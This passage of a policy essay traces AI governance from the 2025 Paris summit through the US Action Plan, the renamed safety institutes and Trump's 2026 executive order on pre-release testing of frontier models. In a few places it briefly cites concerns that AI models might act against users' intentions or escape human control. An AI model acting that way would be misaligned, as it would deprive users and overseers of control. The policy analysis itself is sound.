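Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. Amodei's argument began with timing. By 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems might have the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so governments could not wait for several more summits before acting. He wanted the next one to take up three subjects:

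- Democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips.
- Governments needed to deal with the use of AI to make weapons and with the possibility that models would act against their users' intentions. He wanted them to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to support testing by outside evaluators.
- Governments needed to measure AI's effects on jobs and eventually make sure that everyone shared in the gains.

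Amodei and Vance agreed about chips and authoritarian rivals. They disagreed about whether the government needed to enforce companies' safety promises, and about work, where Amodei expected a change that could be the largest in the history of the labor market. A few weeks later, Amodei was blunter on the *Hard Fork* podcast. He said "some people are going to look like fools", referring to the officials and business leaders in Paris, as transcribed by the blogger Reece (2025).

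Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, made the scientific case for paying attention to these risks. He had led the first International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit with contributions from about a hundred experts. The report described how general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control. The leaders at Bletchley had commissioned it, but the Paris declaration does not mention it. CSIS called Bengio "omnipresent" at the side events, where much of the discussion of advanced AI's risks took place.

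The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thanked Macron on February 6 for the summit's "clear focus on Action". Within a week, after the text of the declaration became known, it urged countries not to sign, arguing that the statement was vague and unambitious. Its co-founder Max Tegmark called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" for international cooperation, in a column carried by the Deccan Herald. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, another campaign group, complained to Transformer that the draft contained no action on AI risk.

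Other critics of the earlier summits welcomed the change. The contributor to the University of Oxford's commentary thought Bletchley had focused too much on threats to human existence, and preferred the Paris declaration's attention to human rights, sustainability and work. Vance argued for moving away from safety on different grounds, and his government reportedly refused to endorse the language this contributor favored.

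The most enthusiastic response came from the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had criticized Biden's order before Congress. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* treats the speech as the end of a "rapid one-month course-correction" that began when Trump revoked that order. It argues that cautious regulation weakens American and European companies, and that autocratic states, above all China, then supply the technology and shape what people can say with it. It cites Europe's failure to produce leading technology companies as evidence. Regulation, scarcer investment and a market divided by language may all have contributed to that failure, and the institute does not separate these causes. The institute also gives Vance too much credit for resetting an agenda that France had begun to change in 2024.

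European leaders answered Vance mainly with promises of investment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke directly after him. He did not stay to listen, according to CSIS, but the two met separately that day. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of public money to add to €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. Macron had already announced €109 billion for France. Macron described a European approach based on protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, and left out the fundamental rights and safety that had been central to EU policy since 2020.

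The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift between the United States, Europe and China. That was true of regulation and trade, but Washington, Paris and Brussels were closer on how much attention a summit should give to AI's dangers than the argument over the declaration suggested. Work on safety continued in the background. France had announced its own AI safety body on February 3, and China described a new organization as its counterpart to the Western institutes. Some European officials were so disappointed by the results that they told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end.

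### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026. In a podcast on the summit, Brookings (2026) described its subjects as AI's opportunities and the divides between people with and without access to the technology. A Carnegie Endowment discussion afterward covered whether the shift from extreme risks to economic opportunity was progress or a loss of focus, and what the following summit, in Geneva, could achieve if the United States and Britain were withdrawing from multilateral agreements.

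The United States signed the declaration at the later summit in New Delhi, which suggests that in Paris it had objected to the particular text and not to joint statements in general. But its delegate told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

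## What followed: the Action Plan, the renamed institutes and the return of pre-release review

On February 6, 2025, five days before Vance spoke in Paris, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go in the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. It received 8,755 comments by the March 15 deadline, according to *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. OpenAI and Google both quoted Vance's speech in their submissions. Google added that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and that this was starting to change.

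The large submissions had much in common. Just Security, a law and policy site, found that many commenters wanted more energy for data centers, wider use of AI and a single national policy in place of differing state laws. They disagreed more about copyright and chip exports.

### What companies and their critics asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed on the company's behalf that developers voluntarily work with the federal government on testing in exchange for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. Google also asked for a federal override in its *Response* (2025), but did not offer testing in exchange.

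Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, wanted Washington to govern the market for models and the states to punish harmful conduct within their borders. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argued that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover much of the harm people could do with AI. It opposed rules on how developers build models, because some startups have no lawyer on staff. Cruz and Vance had made a similar argument about large incumbents, though Andreessen Horowitz stood to profit from the startups it wanted to protect.

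OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted copyright law to let developers train models on protected works. Lehane called this a matter of national security and said the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not. Google wanted to spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with rights holders. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, objected in a letter to the same office, arguing that AI companies should negotiate licenses as other industries do. Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated what licenses would cost, so their submissions do not show that American developers would lose the race if they had to pay for data.

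The developers disagreed about export controls. Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration had published the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips those in the middle tier could buy. Google thought the rule burdened American cloud companies too heavily. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove its caps. Anthropic (2025) wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and to lower the limit on how many chips a buyer in the middle tier could order without review. That limit was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million.

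All three developers wanted the government to be able to test advanced models, a month after Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Google proposed that a company's home government test its models once and that other countries accept the results. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact for the industry. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute, and reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Only Anthropic suggested that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that AI would advance further during Trump's term and that the administration's decisions would be pivotal.

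OpenAI also asked Trump to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting requirement, to give data centers priority for gas turbines and transformers. Setting such priorities is a stronger power than the one Biden had used.

### The Action Plan of July 23, 2025

The White House presented the plan as a continuation of the revocation. It wrote in the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was more accurate than its January fact sheet, which had treated the burden as already in place. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind companies.

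OpenAI and Google got part of what they wanted on state laws. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The administration went further in December 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026, when the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

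The plan made no recommendation on copyright, but Trump sided with AI developers in his speech launching it. He said they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from.

Both sides of the export argument could claim some success. The White House called for a program to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also recommended new controls on parts for chip-making machines, and features to reveal an advanced chip's location. But the administration had already withdrawn the diffusion rule in May. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, as Anthropic had asked, then agreed in July to let them resume.

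Anthropic did best on testing. The White House acknowledged that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It told the renamed US institute to work with developers to examine frontier models for these risks. It also admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and recommended a research program on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It was stricter than Biden on synthetic DNA, because it wanted federally funded laboratories to use only suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary assurances.

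Other recommendations came from Trump's campaign against what he saw as political bias in AI. NIST was to delete references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guide to managing AI risks. The government was to buy language models only from developers that kept them free of "top-down ideological bias".

Supporters of safety testing liked much of the Action Plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) listed the section on evaluating frontier models first, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the attention to testing but also asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Without such standards, the government would learn about a model's dangers only if the company chose to cooperate.

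### The renamed institutes

Britain was the first to rename its institute, three days after the Paris summit. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him saying the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

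The mandate did change a little. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and producing child sexual abuse images. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling bias through other programs. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether or not the public could download them.

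The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a turn toward military uses. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) pointed to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models could themselves weaken national security. But Kyle's letter does not read as a retreat from the concerns raised at Bletchley. He cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing the models but also "from the models themselves", a danger Vance had not mentioned in Paris.

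The American announcement was more hostile to the old institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long. He gave no example, and the institute had never had regulatory power.

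CAISI would stay within NIST and, like its predecessor, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick limited this testing to "demonstrable risks", which could exclude dangers that researchers expect but have not yet observed. He also gave the center two tasks that suited the administration's wider aims: looking for back doors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

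MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was more accurate about testing. In May 2026 the center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

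Carvao's worry about accountability looks stronger given what happened a year after the renaming. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By October the center had a third name, which appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025, before the center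 was first renamed.

Some technical work continued. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a test of AI models' risks in chemistry, developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Because Scale published the test, its release does not contradict the report that the center had stopped publishing its own findings.

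### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

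Trump planned to sign an order on such models on May 21, with technology executives present, but canceled the event. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony.

The main known change gave the government less time with a model. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the new text cut it from 90 days to 30 and was otherwise "substantially the same". Cooksey, whose firm lobbies for businesses, called this a minor win for the industry, which had also complained about letting the government decide which models the order covered. Trump can't have removed a formal licensing requirement, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA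 for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the May draft, like the final order, already ruled out mandatory licensing.

The final text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The process has three steps:

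1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

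Press reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), for example, says the government gets access before models go out "more broadly". But a model can reach partners months before the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026 and launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. If the order had applied, a 30-day review before the April release would have begun in March, while one before the June 9 launch would have begun on May 10, after the partners had Mythos Preview.

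The rest of the order dealt with computer security. It called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find and fix software flaws, and directed prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed by hacking with AI.

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Computing power used in training, or the size of a computing cluster | Hacking ability, measured by a classified test |
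| Legal force on developers | Mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What developers share | Training plans, security measures and the results of their own tests | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks behind the review | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and loss of human control | Cyber threats |
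| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency; Commerce is consulted |

Each trigger has a weakness. A company can calculate its computing power before training begins, but that figure is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. A hacking test measures the danger directly, but it cannot be run until the model exists, and because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot check whether its model meets it. The test could also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

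Trump's order is closer to the access agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 than to Biden's reporting duty. It added a classified threshold, gave the NSA the deciding role and involved the government in choosing who received a model first.

### Withdrawals, secrecy and two readings of the order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described these events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argues that the government now licenses models in practice.

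The order did not authorize the withdrawal. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, and section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But that clause does not affect other laws, including export laws. In taking a model off the market, Commerce therefore went beyond what Biden's reporting requirement had ever allowed.

The White House announced on August 3, two days after the deadline, that the framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. In *Towards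 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, the Federation of American Scientists argued that the public should not have to accept AI's outputs without evidence that outsiders could verify.

Law firms disagreed from the start about how much the order mattered. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) called it the most comprehensive action on AI governance of Trump's second term, but noted that the White House denied overseeing models. Ropes & Gray subtitled its alert "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". On this reading, Trump had returned to an idea from the Biden order he revoked in January 2025, that the government should examine the most capable models before their wide release.

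Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) instead described it as a "light-touch" order about cyber risks. The text supports this narrower reading. Trump praised his removal of Biden's "bureaucratic constraints" in the opening paragraph, and he did not restore compulsory reporting or the provisions on civil rights, workers and privacy. The case for a reversal rests mainly on the withdrawal that Commerce forced on Anthropic under export law. That single case is weak evidence of a permanent licensing system, but it does show that a company could not safely treat the government's requests as optional.

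Trump's remarks that November were consistent with both readings. Reuters reported that early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
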